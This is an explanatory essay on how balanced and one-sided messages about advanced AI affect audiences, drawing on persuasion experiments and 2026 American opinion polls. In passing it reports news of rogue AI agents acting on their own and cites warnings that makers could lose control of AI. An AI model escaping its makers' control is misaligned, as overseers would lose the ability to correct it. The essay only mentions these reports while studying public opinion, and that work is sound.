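# How audiences respond to balanced and one-sided messages about advanced AI

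## What balanced and one-sided messages are, and how responses are measured

The public learns about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly from messages such as speeches, news reports, advertisements, campaign posters and the explanations that pollsters put before their questions. Some of these mention only what society might gain from AI, some only what it might lose, and some both. Researchers who study persuasion and risk communication want to know how that choice affects audiences, for instance whether it leaves people more worried or more willing to support a new law. They have studied this question for decades with other subjects, but experiments on messages about AI are recent, and few of them test a balanced message directly.

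A one-sided message gives only benefits, only risks, or only the arguments for one conclusion. People usually call the alternative "balanced", but that word covers two different things. For example, suppose a librarian drafts four versions of a short notice about future AI for a public library's entrance hall.

| Version | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Benefits only | Within twenty years AI may do most scientific work better than people can. It could find cures for cancers that now kill millions, and make clean energy cheap. |
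| Risks only | Within twenty years AI may do most scientific work better than people can. It could help a small group build a biological weapon, and its makers could lose control of it, with human extinction as the worst outcome. |
| Benefits and risks | Within twenty years AI may do most scientific work better than people can. It could find cures for cancers that now kill millions. It could also help a small group build a biological weapon, and its makers could lose control of it, with human extinction as the worst outcome. |
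| Argument and counterargument | Some researchers think that AI could cause human extinction, because nobody knows how to make sure it pursues the goals its makers intend. Others disagree. They expect engineers to find and fix such faults, as they have with earlier machines, and they see no reason why a capable system would seek power at all. |

The librarian could defend either of the last two notices as balanced. A reader can believe everything in the benefits-and-risks notice, because a cure for cancer is no reason to doubt that someone could misuse the same knowledge of biology. But the argument-and-counterargument notice contains claims that conflict. If engineers will reliably find and fix the faults, then the extinction claim is false, or at least far less likely than its supporters think.

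A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. The political scientist James Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, describes a common model in which a person's attitude is a weighted sum:

Attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Each v is the person's judgement of the thing on one dimension, and each w is that dimension's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Druckman gives the example of a housing development that someone expects to help the economy and harm the environment. With invented scores of +4 for the economy and −2 for the environment, and equal weights, the person's attitude is +1. A speaker who talks only about the environment may raise its weight to 0.8. The attitude then falls to −0.8, although the person's beliefs about the houses haven't changed. Researchers call this a framing effect, a change in opinion caused by which considerations a message emphasises.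 A different speaker might show that the builders will protect the local wetland, which raises the environment score from −2 to −0.5. At equal weights, the attitude rises to +1.75, this time because a belief has changed.

On this model, the benefits-and-risks notice gives readers a second consideration to weigh against the danger. It could make people friendlier to AI while leaving their estimate of the danger as high as the risks-only notice would. Counterarguments are meant to lower that estimate. Someone who thinks the extinction risk is real therefore has more reason to object to counterarguments than to a list of benefits, since only the counterarguments dispute the warning. But actual readers may not keep benefits and risks separate. Reading about cures may make a person feel that the whole technology is safer, and only an experiment can settle whether it does.

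Real counterarguments also tend to vary in whether they contradict the claim they respond to. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a news report from November, opens with Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that superintelligent AI built with current methods would end in catastrophe. Sceptics then reply that talk of doomsday distracts from more immediate effects of AI and could lead to regulation that favours the largest companies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown. Only LeCun's reply contradicts Scher, since the complaint about distraction could be right even if Scher is too. Persuasion researchers also distinguish messages that answer the objections they raise (refutational) from those that leave them unanswered (non-refutational).

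### Who sends such messages

All four kinds were in circulation in 2026. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published a benefit-and-risk message on 22 November, in a long post about the arrival of superintelligence (NDTV, *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'*). TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as expecting AI to become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field". Wang also wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

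Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written about the risks and benefits of AI largely in separate essays. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes the risks and refers to his earlier essay on what AI could do for biology, economic development and peace. Someone who reads only one of them gets a largely one-sided message, although Amodei clearly holds both views.

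Campaigners mostly focus on the danger. The headline on the website of the campaign group ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*, puts the extinction risk on a par with nuclear war, and the line below it proposes prohibiting superintelligent AI. On the other side, technology executives were paying for advertisements in favour of AI data centres, as Wilkins (2026) reported in September in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*. The United States government also promotes AI. According to Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, the administration was casting effective altruists, who in this debate concentrate on reducing harm from AI, as the enemy. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026), collects similar material from the same weeks. President Trump called the alarm a hoax, and Vice President Vance called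 the industry's own pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse". Both men were attacking the motives of the people giving the warning more than their reasons.

Reporters tend to present both argument and counterargument. An Associated Press story of 14 September, which ABC7 ran as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), described new warnings from inside the industry as reviving a long-running debate.

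### Which AI the message is about

"Advanced AI" here means systems that would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. "Transformative AI" refers to much the same systems but defines them by their effects, as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Amodei prefers "Powerful AI", which he describes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* defines superintelligence, a stronger term, as self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every domain, and notes that Trump uses nearly the same word for AI in general.

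That overlap could lead people to misunderstand a message or a survey question. When MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction in November 2026, rcc (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the campaign never defined superintelligence and guessed that many viewers would take the word in Trump's sense. Nobody has tested this guess, but the same misunderstanding could now affect polls that ask Americans whether to ban superintelligence.

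Most studies ask about something vaguer than advanced AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. Most of the questions are about AI in general, and the next largest group is about particular uses such as medicine. A respondent who hears only "AI" may think of a chatbot, a face-recognition camera or a robot in a film. An experiment that shifts opinion of "AI" does not necessarily shift opinion of a system that outperforms every living scientist, so a reader needs to know what the study's text described.

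### What a message can change

Researchers use "response" to mean several things, and one can change without the others changing. The table lists seven of them, each with an invented example of a question that could measure it.

| Outcome | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe? |
| Perceived benefit | How much will AI improve medicine? |
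| Support for development | Should companies go on building more capable AI? |
| Support for regulation or a pause | Should the government be able to block the release of a dangerous AI model? |
| Trust in the speaker | Is the writer of this text honest with the public? |
| Willingness to act | Would you write to your representative about AI? |
| Factual understanding | True or false: engineers write out by hand the rules by which a chatbot answers. (False.) |

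Perceived risk and perceived benefit can rise together, which a single scale from "mostly risks" to "mostly benefits" would hide. People can also be hopeful about AI and still support regulating it. In his June essay, Amodei looks forward to faster growth and to treatments for diseases that have none today, and he also wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Surveys can capture this combination by asking about each view separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents how strongly AI in a given area would affect them, then whether the effect would be mainly positive or negative, and, on a separate scale, how far they supported particular proposals for regulation.

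Messages can also affect opinion and action differently. Druckman describes an experiment he ran with Toby Bolsen on carbon nanotubes, a material with uses in solar energy. Participants read arguments in favour, such as lower energy costs, or arguments against, such as health risks, and some of the texts cited a supporting scientific study. The arguments changed opinions with or without the study, but they changed people's intention to use the technology only when the study was cited, apparently because facts made people surer of their opinions. Adam Levine and Reuben Kline found that messages about climate change's threats to health or the food supply raised support for clean-energy policy, but in a parallel experiment messages of this type made people less likely to join a climate group. Druckman's explanation is that talk of loss also reminds people how little time and money they have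 to spare.

Knowledge is another separate outcome. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, found that people who were interested in AI and sought information about it were more aware of European Union rules, but that this did not translate directly into support for regulation. Because the study was not an experiment, it cannot show how uninterested people would respond to being given information.

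The research covers these outcomes unevenly. In the public surveys that Dreksler and colleagues examined, 88% of the questions were about what people think or know, 7% were about behaviour and 4% were about feelings. They warn that people who support a use of AI do not necessarily intend to use it themselves. The surveys therefore mostly measure opinion, while a campaigner may care more about who takes part.

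### How researchers measure the change

Showing people several messages and asking which one convinces them is a poor way to measure persuasion. Druckman cites the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who found that such ratings predict which message will actually persuade people about as well as a coin toss.

A randomised experiment compares groups instead. Suppose the librarian recruits 2,000 visitors and tosses a coin for each to decide whether they read the risks-only notice or one about opening hours. The visitors who read about opening hours are the control group. A control group gets either no message or a neutral one, and shows how people would have answered anyway. The coin toss makes the comparison fair because it spreads older visitors, anxious visitors and visitors who work in software roughly equally between the two groups, along with people who differ in ways the librarian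 never thought of. Any sizeable difference in the answers must then come from the notice.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) illustrates what random assignment can and cannot settle. The researchers asked members of the public and AI researchers to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model has experiences of its own. They randomly assigned participants to a control, "safeguards" or "no safeguards" condition, then asked them to rate their support for the project. Support differed between the three conditions by much more than chance would produce, and because assignment was random, the wording caused the difference. The public's average support was also 0.29 points lower than that of the AI researchers. Participants were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so that gap might reflect age, income, sex or any other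 difference between them.

To compare results across studies with different scales, researchers convert them to an effect size, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the individual answers are. If visitors who read the risks-only notice average 4.6 on a seven-point scale of worry, the control group averages 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d = (4.6 − 4.3) / 1.5 = 0.2, which is by convention a small effect. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the notice would be more worried than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the notice had no effect.

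Whether a study can detect an effect like that depends on its sample size. With 1,000 people in each group, a measured d of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. With 50 in each group, the margin is about 0.4, so the result is compatible with a fair-sized effect, no effect, or a small effect in the opposite direction. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small study is therefore weak evidence that a message does nothing.

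Random assignment differs from random sampling. The librarian's coin flips make the two groups similar to each other, but library visitors may still differ from the country as a whole. Of the 112 studies whose recruitment method Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and 43% used online volunteers without any quota or adjustment.

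A before-and-after study without a control group is weaker than any of these designs. Suppose the librarian asks visitors about AI on 1 September 2026, hangs up the risks-only notice, asks again on 1 October, and finds that average worry has risen from 4.3 to 4.9. In those weeks the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic issued their warnings and the president called the alarm a hoax. If worry at a similar branch without the notice rose from 4.3 to 4.7 over the same month, the notice accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.6-point rise. Asking both questions in one sitting rules out the effect of news in between, but people can guess what the questioner hopes to hear, and the first question may start them thinking about AI before they read the notice.

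## What persuasion research on other subjects predicts

Psychologists started comparing one-sided and two-sided messages during the Second World War, and researchers have since run more than a hundred such experiments, on subjects from army morale to binge drinking. Others have studied how people weigh the risks and benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and nanotechnology. These studies suggest how people might react to a message about superintelligence, but they can't show how people will react, and a few of their predictions conflict.

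### Soldiers and the war in the Pacific

In early 1945 the United States Army worried that its soldiers expected the war to end soon. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, who did research for the War Department, used the problem to settle a dispute among the producers of army orientation programmes. Some producers thought that mentioning the other side only raises doubts. Others replied that listeners who already disagree go over their own objections while the speaker talks, and resent a speaker who ignores them. The three researchers published their experiment in 1949, and Schramm (1960) reprinted their account in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

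The researchers compared two radio programmes in which a commentator concluded that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided programme ran for about 15 minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the size of the army it had not yet used and the determination of its people. The two-sided programme gave the same material but ran about four minutes longer, because the commentator also raised opposing points, such as American naval victories and Japan's shipping losses, wherever they were relevant. It still didn't give the two sides equal time. According to the textbook chapter *The Communication*, the researchers used two experimental groups of 214 soldiers and a control group of 197. The men filled in anonymous questionnaires before and after, with unrelated questions mixed in so that they wouldn't suspect a test.

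On average, the two programmes worked about equally well. The share of men who expected the fighting to last more than another year and a half rose from 37% to 59% after the one-sided programme and from 38% to 59% after the two-sided one, while in the control group it fell from 36% to 34%. A difference appeared only when Hovland and his colleagues divided the men by their earlier opinion and their schooling. The table gives the net percentage of men who moved towards the commentator's view.

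| Soldiers | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| Had expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

The two-sided programme did better with opponents and the better educated, and the one-sided programme with everyone else. This rule, which textbooks have repeated ever since, comes from small groups. Only about 80 men in each audience had initially expected a long war, and the 12-point gap among those who had expected a short one could be due to chance.

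The two-sided programme also failed to mention that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, a possibility many soldiers had already considered. Hovland's team suspected that this omission hurt the two-sided programme more than the one-sided one, because listeners are more likely to notice what a speaker has left out when he seems to cover both sides. The commentator was also wrong, since Japan surrendered about three months after the victory in Europe. The experiment measured whether soldiers came to agree with him, and a message can increase agreement while making people's beliefs less accurate.

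More recent work by Mengran Xu and Richard Petty supports part of the rule about opponents. They found that people with strong or moral convictions reported being more open to an opposing view when the message first acknowledged their own, but their attitudes did not show a matching change.

### Why it helps to answer objections

The commentator in the two-sided programme brought up American advantages and argued that the war would be long in spite of them. Other speakers mention an objection without answering it. Daniel O'Keefe analysed these two kinds of message separately in a 1999 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier experiments. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises his results as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the choice of message made no difference.

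| Type of message, compared with a one-sided message | Studies | Average r | Roughly the same as Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational two-sided (answers the objections) | 42 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Non-refutational two-sided (leaves them unanswered) | 65 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

These effects are small. With d = 0.16, a randomly chosen reader of the refutational message would agree with the speaker more than a randomly chosen reader of the one-sided message about 55% of the time. For the non-refutational message, the figure is about 47%.

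O'Keefe's explanation is that a speaker who raises an objection without answering it gives the audience a reason to disagree. Suppose the librarian wants visitors to take extinction seriously, and writes that some engineers expect to find and fix dangerous faults in AI, as they have with earlier machines. A visitor who had never thought of this may find it reassuring. The librarian could give the visitor a reason to doubt that reassurance by adding that engineers fixed many of those earlier faults after an accident, and that a system which had escaped human control might not allow a second attempt.

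Mike Allen and colleagues had already found the same order. They tested 17 messages in *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), and refutational messages came first, one-sided messages second and non-refutational messages last. Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found the same order. The number of messages matters because an experiment with a single pair of texts can't separate the effect of answering objections from the quality of those texts.

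The results for credibility, meaning how honest and competent the speaker seems, differ somewhat from those for persuasion. In O'Keefe's meta-analysis, refutational messages gained both credibility and agreement. Advertisements that admitted a fault without answering it also gained credibility and were no less persuasive, perhaps because people expect advertisers to hide faults. Messages on social and political questions that left the opposing argument unanswered did not gain credibility. *The impact of refutation on credibility* directly compared refutational and non-refutational messages in an experiment with 853 teenagers, who read warnings about binge drinking or marijuana. Refutation made both the source and the message more credible, though the size of the gain depended on how mixed the arguments about the issue were and on whether the text was emotional or rational.

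*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) gives reason to be careful with all of these averages. It reanalyzed the 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, which had 20,111 participants in total. The average effect was close to zero (r = −0.002), partly because the analysis pooled refutational and non-refutational messages, whose effects point in opposite directions. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the next similar study's result should fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. The next study could therefore plausibly find an effect of more than half a standard deviation (Cohen's d) in either direction.

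Specifying the kind of message or the audience usually leaves the direction of the effect uncertain. Across the message choices they reviewed, O'Keefe and Hoeken found 93 cases with enough studies to check one such condition, and in 90 of them the interval still included both positive and negative values. They add that two versions may both persuade people well even when the difference between them is small. Answering objections is therefore a reasonable bet for the librarian, but she would still have to test her own notice.

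### Resistance to later arguments

All of these comparisons measure opinion soon after the message. Someone who reads a warning about AI today may read a rebuttal next week, so the higher agreement a message gets at first may not last.

In an experiment published in 1953, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis found that a one-sided talk was almost as persuasive as a two-sided one, but lost nearly all of its effect once listeners heard an opposing talk. High-school students heard either a one-sided or a two-sided talk arguing that the Soviet Union wouldn't be able to produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. A week later, half of each group heard a second talk that argued the opposite. Among students who heard only the first talk, the net share who had moved towards the first speaker's view was 64% for the one-sided version and 69% for the two-sided version. Among those who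 heard both talks, the figures were 2% and 61%.

William McGuire proposed an explanation, called inoculation theory, by analogy with vaccination. People raised in a germ-free environment have no resistance to disease, and similarly, people who have never heard a belief attacked have never had to defend it. Exposing them to a weak attack, along with an answer to it, should prepare them for a strong one. McGuire tested the theory in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), using four health beliefs that students hardly ever questioned, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year.

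He told 168 psychology students that they were trying out a test of analytic thinking for government officials, and had them underline the main points in passages of about 600 words. A supportive passage gave two reasons for the belief. A refutational passage raised two objections, such as that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and answered them in detail. An attack passage argued that the belief was mistaken, using either the objections that the student had seen answered or new ones. Afterwards the students rated their agreement with the belief on a 15-point scale. Those who had read neither a defence of the belief nor an attack on it averaged 12.44. The table shows the averages for students who read an attack.

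| What students read before the attack | Attack with the objections already answered | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive passage only | not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refutational passage only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both passages | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation protected the belief almost completely against the objections it had dealt with. It did nothing on its own against new objections, and the supportive passage alone gave no statistically significant protection against them either. The two together helped against both kinds of objection. McGuire had predicted this. He reasoned that people ignore arguments for what they think is obvious until something shows them that the belief can be attacked.

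Some of the students read a defence but no attack. Among them, the supportive passage alone raised agreement to 13.48, significantly higher than the 11.30 average for students who read only the refutational passage. A researcher who measured opinion straight after the first message would have recommended the supportive passage, even though it did not hold up against a later attack.

Later studies have mostly supported the theory. John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010) pooled 54 tests and found that inoculation made people more resistant to persuasion than either supportive messages or no message. It worked about equally well against new objections and those already answered, so McGuire's 9.96 looks unusually poor. But McGuire's theory was about beliefs that people had never heard anyone dispute. By autumn 2026, Americans who followed the news had heard the president call the alarm about AI a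 hoax, so an inoculating message about AI risk would often arrive after the attack. McGuire's students who read the defence after the attack did about as well as those who read it before, which is somewhat encouraging for campaigners in that position, although the whole experiment took place in one two-hour session.

Inoculation requires the speaker to raise objections that the audience may not know. In his doctoral thesis, *Argumentative Message Structure and Prior Familiarity as Predictors of Source Credibility*, Weston accepted the usual view that two-sided messages suit audiences who disagree, but advised against raising opposing arguments they hadn't already met. Both could be right, because an unfamiliar objection may reduce agreement at first but prevent a larger loss later.

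### When both sides compete

Two-sided messages in this tradition still argue for a conclusion. Most news reports don't, and a public library might prefer a notice that doesn't. Research on competing frames comes closer to these cases. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave adults and students different combinations of arguments on two local controversies: whether to limit building around a city and whether to let an extremist group hold a rally.

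They had first asked other people to rate how effective each argument was. For the building proposal, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour and the cost of housing was a strong argument against, while appeals to community spirit and doubts about voters' competence were weak. When participants read two strong arguments on opposite sides, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had read neither. When a strong argument met a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong one, even if participants saw the weak one more often. In the weighted-sum model from the previous section, two equally strong emphases bring the weights back to roughly where they started.

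This gives a clear prediction only if we know which argument is stronger. Chong and Druckman relied on ratings of argument strength, and O'Keefe's work suggests that such ratings poorly predict which message will persuade. The more extreme claim is also not necessarily the stronger one. The harm in "AI could end humanity" is far larger than the gain in "AI could cure cancers", but a reader who finds extinction far-fetched may give the first claim little weight.

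Opposing messages also usually reach people at different times. In a later study (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the two sides by days or weeks. The earlier message's effect faded and most participants followed the most recent one, although people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stay with it. A library notice that contains both sides presents them together, but someone who reads an essay on the benefits of AI one month and an essay on the risks the next may agree with the second.

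Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested competing frames about AI in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They also reviewed earlier research on other subjects and concluded that presenting two sides can neutralise framing effects and draw people towards the middle. They cite an exception, a climate change experiment by Erik Nisbet and colleagues (2013), in which the effect of competing frames depended on how open-minded the participants were. Opposed messages did not cancel out for everyone, so an average near the midpoint can hide people who moved in different directions.

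### How benefits can make a technology seem safer

The weighted-sum model treats a person's estimates of risk and benefit as separate. Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson gave a reason to doubt this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They argued that people often judge a technology's risks and benefits from their general feeling about it. If the feeling is good, they judge the benefits high and the risks low, and if it is bad, they do the reverse.

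Riskier technologies tend to bring more benefit, because people don't put up with dangerous ones that do them no good. But when people think a technology is riskier, they usually rate its benefits lower, and Finucane and her colleagues found that this pattern became stronger when participants had little time to reason.

In their second experiment, students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about one of these, then rated it again. Each text described only the risks or only the benefits, as either high or low. Students often changed their rating of the quality that the text had left out. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, and those who read that the risks were high tended to lower their estimate of the benefits. Emir Efendić and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with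 a much larger sample and again found that information about one quality changed judgements of the other.

Feelings may not be the whole explanation. A person who reads that a food preservative is very useful might reasonably infer that regulators have checked it, since they would have had good reason to. This inference would produce the same answers without any emotion. It would also apply less easily to future AI, which no regulator has checked because nobody has built it.

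Finucane and her colleagues never tested a text that described high benefits and high risks together. Their theory suggests that the two would pull the reader's general feeling in opposite directions, and that the stronger pull would influence the reader's estimates of both benefit and risk. Only an experiment on AI can show which pull is stronger for that subject.

### When balanced information divides people

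In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some participants received only a brief definition. The others also read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks.

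The researchers also measured each person's cultural outlook. The people they called hierarchical individualists respect traditional authority and dislike interference with business. Those they called egalitarian communitarians care more about equality and the common good, and are more suspicious of industry. Among people who hadn't read the paragraphs, the two groups had much the same opinion of nanotechnology. Among those who had all read the same balanced paragraphs, hierarchical individualists became more convinced that the benefits outweighed the risks, and egalitarian communitarians became more convinced of the opposite.

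Kahan's explanation is that people fit new information to what they already value. People who trust industry pay more attention to the paragraph on benefits, and those who distrust it to the one on risks. His survey also found that people who already knew about nanotechnology tended to see more benefit in it. Others had taken this as a sign that learning about the technology wins people over, but the experiment suggests that the people who had chosen to learn about it were largely those already inclined to like it.

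Researchers still dispute how common such division is. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments, on subjects including gun control and the minimum wage, to test whether people hold an opinion more strongly after reading evidence against it. They found no sign of this, and concluded in 2020 that such backlash is much rarer than researchers had supposed. Their result weakens the general idea that people interpret new evidence in favor of their own side, but most of their texts argued in one direction. Kahan's readers had material for either conclusion, so their opinions could diverge without anyone rejecting what they had read.

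### Predictions for messages about AI

Research on two-sided messages gives the firmest predictions for a speaker who wants to warn people. Compared with the risks-only notice, a notice that raises the engineers' objection without answering it should persuade slightly fewer readers of the danger, and one that answers it should persuade slightly more. If the gain is as small as O'Keefe's average, the librarian would need a little over 600 visitors per notice to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

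The weighted-sum model predicts that people will perceive as much risk after reading the benefits-and-risks notice as after reading the risks-only notice, while the affect heuristic predicts that they will perceive less. If the affect heuristic is right, campaigners who mention medical cures would weaken their warning.

Competing-frames theory and Kahan's nanotechnology study can both predict that a balanced notice leaves average opinion unchanged. Under competing-frames theory, individual readers stay close to their original view. Under the pattern in Kahan's study, people who trust technology companies become more favourable and people who distrust them become less so, and the two shifts cancel out. Researchers therefore have to compare groups of readers as well as averages. It is not obvious which groups to compare. Kahan's groups differed in their trust in industry, but in 2026 some executives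 of AI companies were themselves warning about the danger, so trust in industry may not divide readers in the same way.

The theories also differ about what happens over time. On McGuire's account, readers who have seen objections answered should resist them later, whereas Chong and Druckman's later work suggests that most readers will forget the first message and follow the next one. Both allow for readers who think hard about what they read, but a short notice in an entrance hall may not get that attention. Research on fear appeals suggests that a frightening message may work differently when it also gives people something to do.

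## Surveys of what people believe before any message

By autumn 2026 most Americans already had an unfavourable opinion of AI. Anyone testing a message has to allow for this, because a warning can add little to the worry of people who are already very worried. Surveys measure these opinions, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The poll came out on 30 September, and since July Americans had heard reports of rogue AI agents and then calls from AI company leaders for a slowdown.

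Those 73% don't all expect a catastrophe. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A person who puts the chance at one in fifty might well be concerned without calling it high. Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The librarian's risks-only notice mentions both a biological weapon and a loss of control, and on these figures more of her visitors would arrive worried about the weapon than about a loss of control.

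The October poll asked about each risk and benefit separately.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| **See a high risk of this** | |
| AI breaks into secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |
| **See a big chance of this** | |
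| Everyday tasks become easier | 34% |
| The United States dominates AI technology | 30% |
| People become more productive | 20% |
| AI creates many new jobs | 13% |

None of these benefits is medical or scientific. Speakers who promote advanced AI usually promise cures and discoveries, which Americans may value more. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a spring survey by Chapman University in which people were more hopeful than afraid about medical advances and new sources of clean energy. So the low figures in the table aren't evidence that people would dismiss the librarian's sentence about cancer.

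Support for regulation was even more common than worry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. An experiment that measures support for such standards has little room to find an increase, since most of the control group will already support them. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow.

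It is less clear how much the events of the summer changed people's minds. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, compared with 55% and 34% in March, as Roser reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), a comparison of five surveys. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reports a fast increase in concern. Both could be right, because a question about daily life may miss a new fear of rogue agents, and someone who went from slightly pessimistic in March to very pessimistic in September would choose "more harm than good" both times.

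Over a longer period, Americans' average concern about AI has stayed the same while Democrats and Republicans have moved in opposite directions. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. According to its report *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Kahan's study of nanotechnology found a similar split among people who had read the same text, but nobody controlled what Americans read about AI in those years, so the poll can't show what caused the split.

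Most of these figures come from the United States, and people elsewhere often have no settled opinion. Pew surveyed people in 37 countries for *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). In 34 of them, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. But in many countries at least a fifth of adults were unsure, and in some middle-income countries around four in ten or more were. A first message about AI might change more minds in countries where many people are unsure than where people have argued about the subject for months, although these surveys didn't test that.

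### How the question changes the answer

A survey question is itself a short message. It mentions some considerations and leaves out others, and people answer with the ones it mentions fresh in their minds.

Two polls from 2025 appear to contradict each other. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares their wording. Ipsos asked Americans whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", and 42% said yes and 41% said no. Pew asked how people felt about AI in daily life, and 50% were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally concerned and excited. The Ipsos question asks for a judgment and brings to mind tools that people choose to use. Pew's question asks about feelings and describes a change happening around people, whether they chose it or not.

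Second Raven, a newsletter about surveys, asked 500 adults the Ipsos question on 30 October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. Ipsos found 41% disagreement, more than twice as much, and chance alone wouldn't produce a gap that large, although Second Raven calls its result familiar. The two surveys may have recruited different kinds of people or offered different answer options.

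In the interviews, most respondents had pictured chatbots such as ChatGPT, while others thought of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic. About 64% had considered only how AI affects individuals, and of these, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 10% saw more drawbacks. The other 36% had also considered effects on society, such as job losses, and of these, 31% saw more benefits and 39% saw more drawbacks.

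Second Raven predicts that general opinion will turn against AI as more people think about society. Its interviews don't establish this, because respondents explained their reasoning after they had answered, and someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify the answer. To test the prediction, researchers would have to randomly assign people a question about society or one about personal effects.

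Other polls support the distinction only in part. In the October ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, but 49% called it bad for themselves and 50% called it good. Yet when Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, a clear majority expected more harm. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pew's August 2024 survey, 43% of the public thought AI was more likely to harm them personally, 24% thought it was more likely to benefit them, and a third were unsure.

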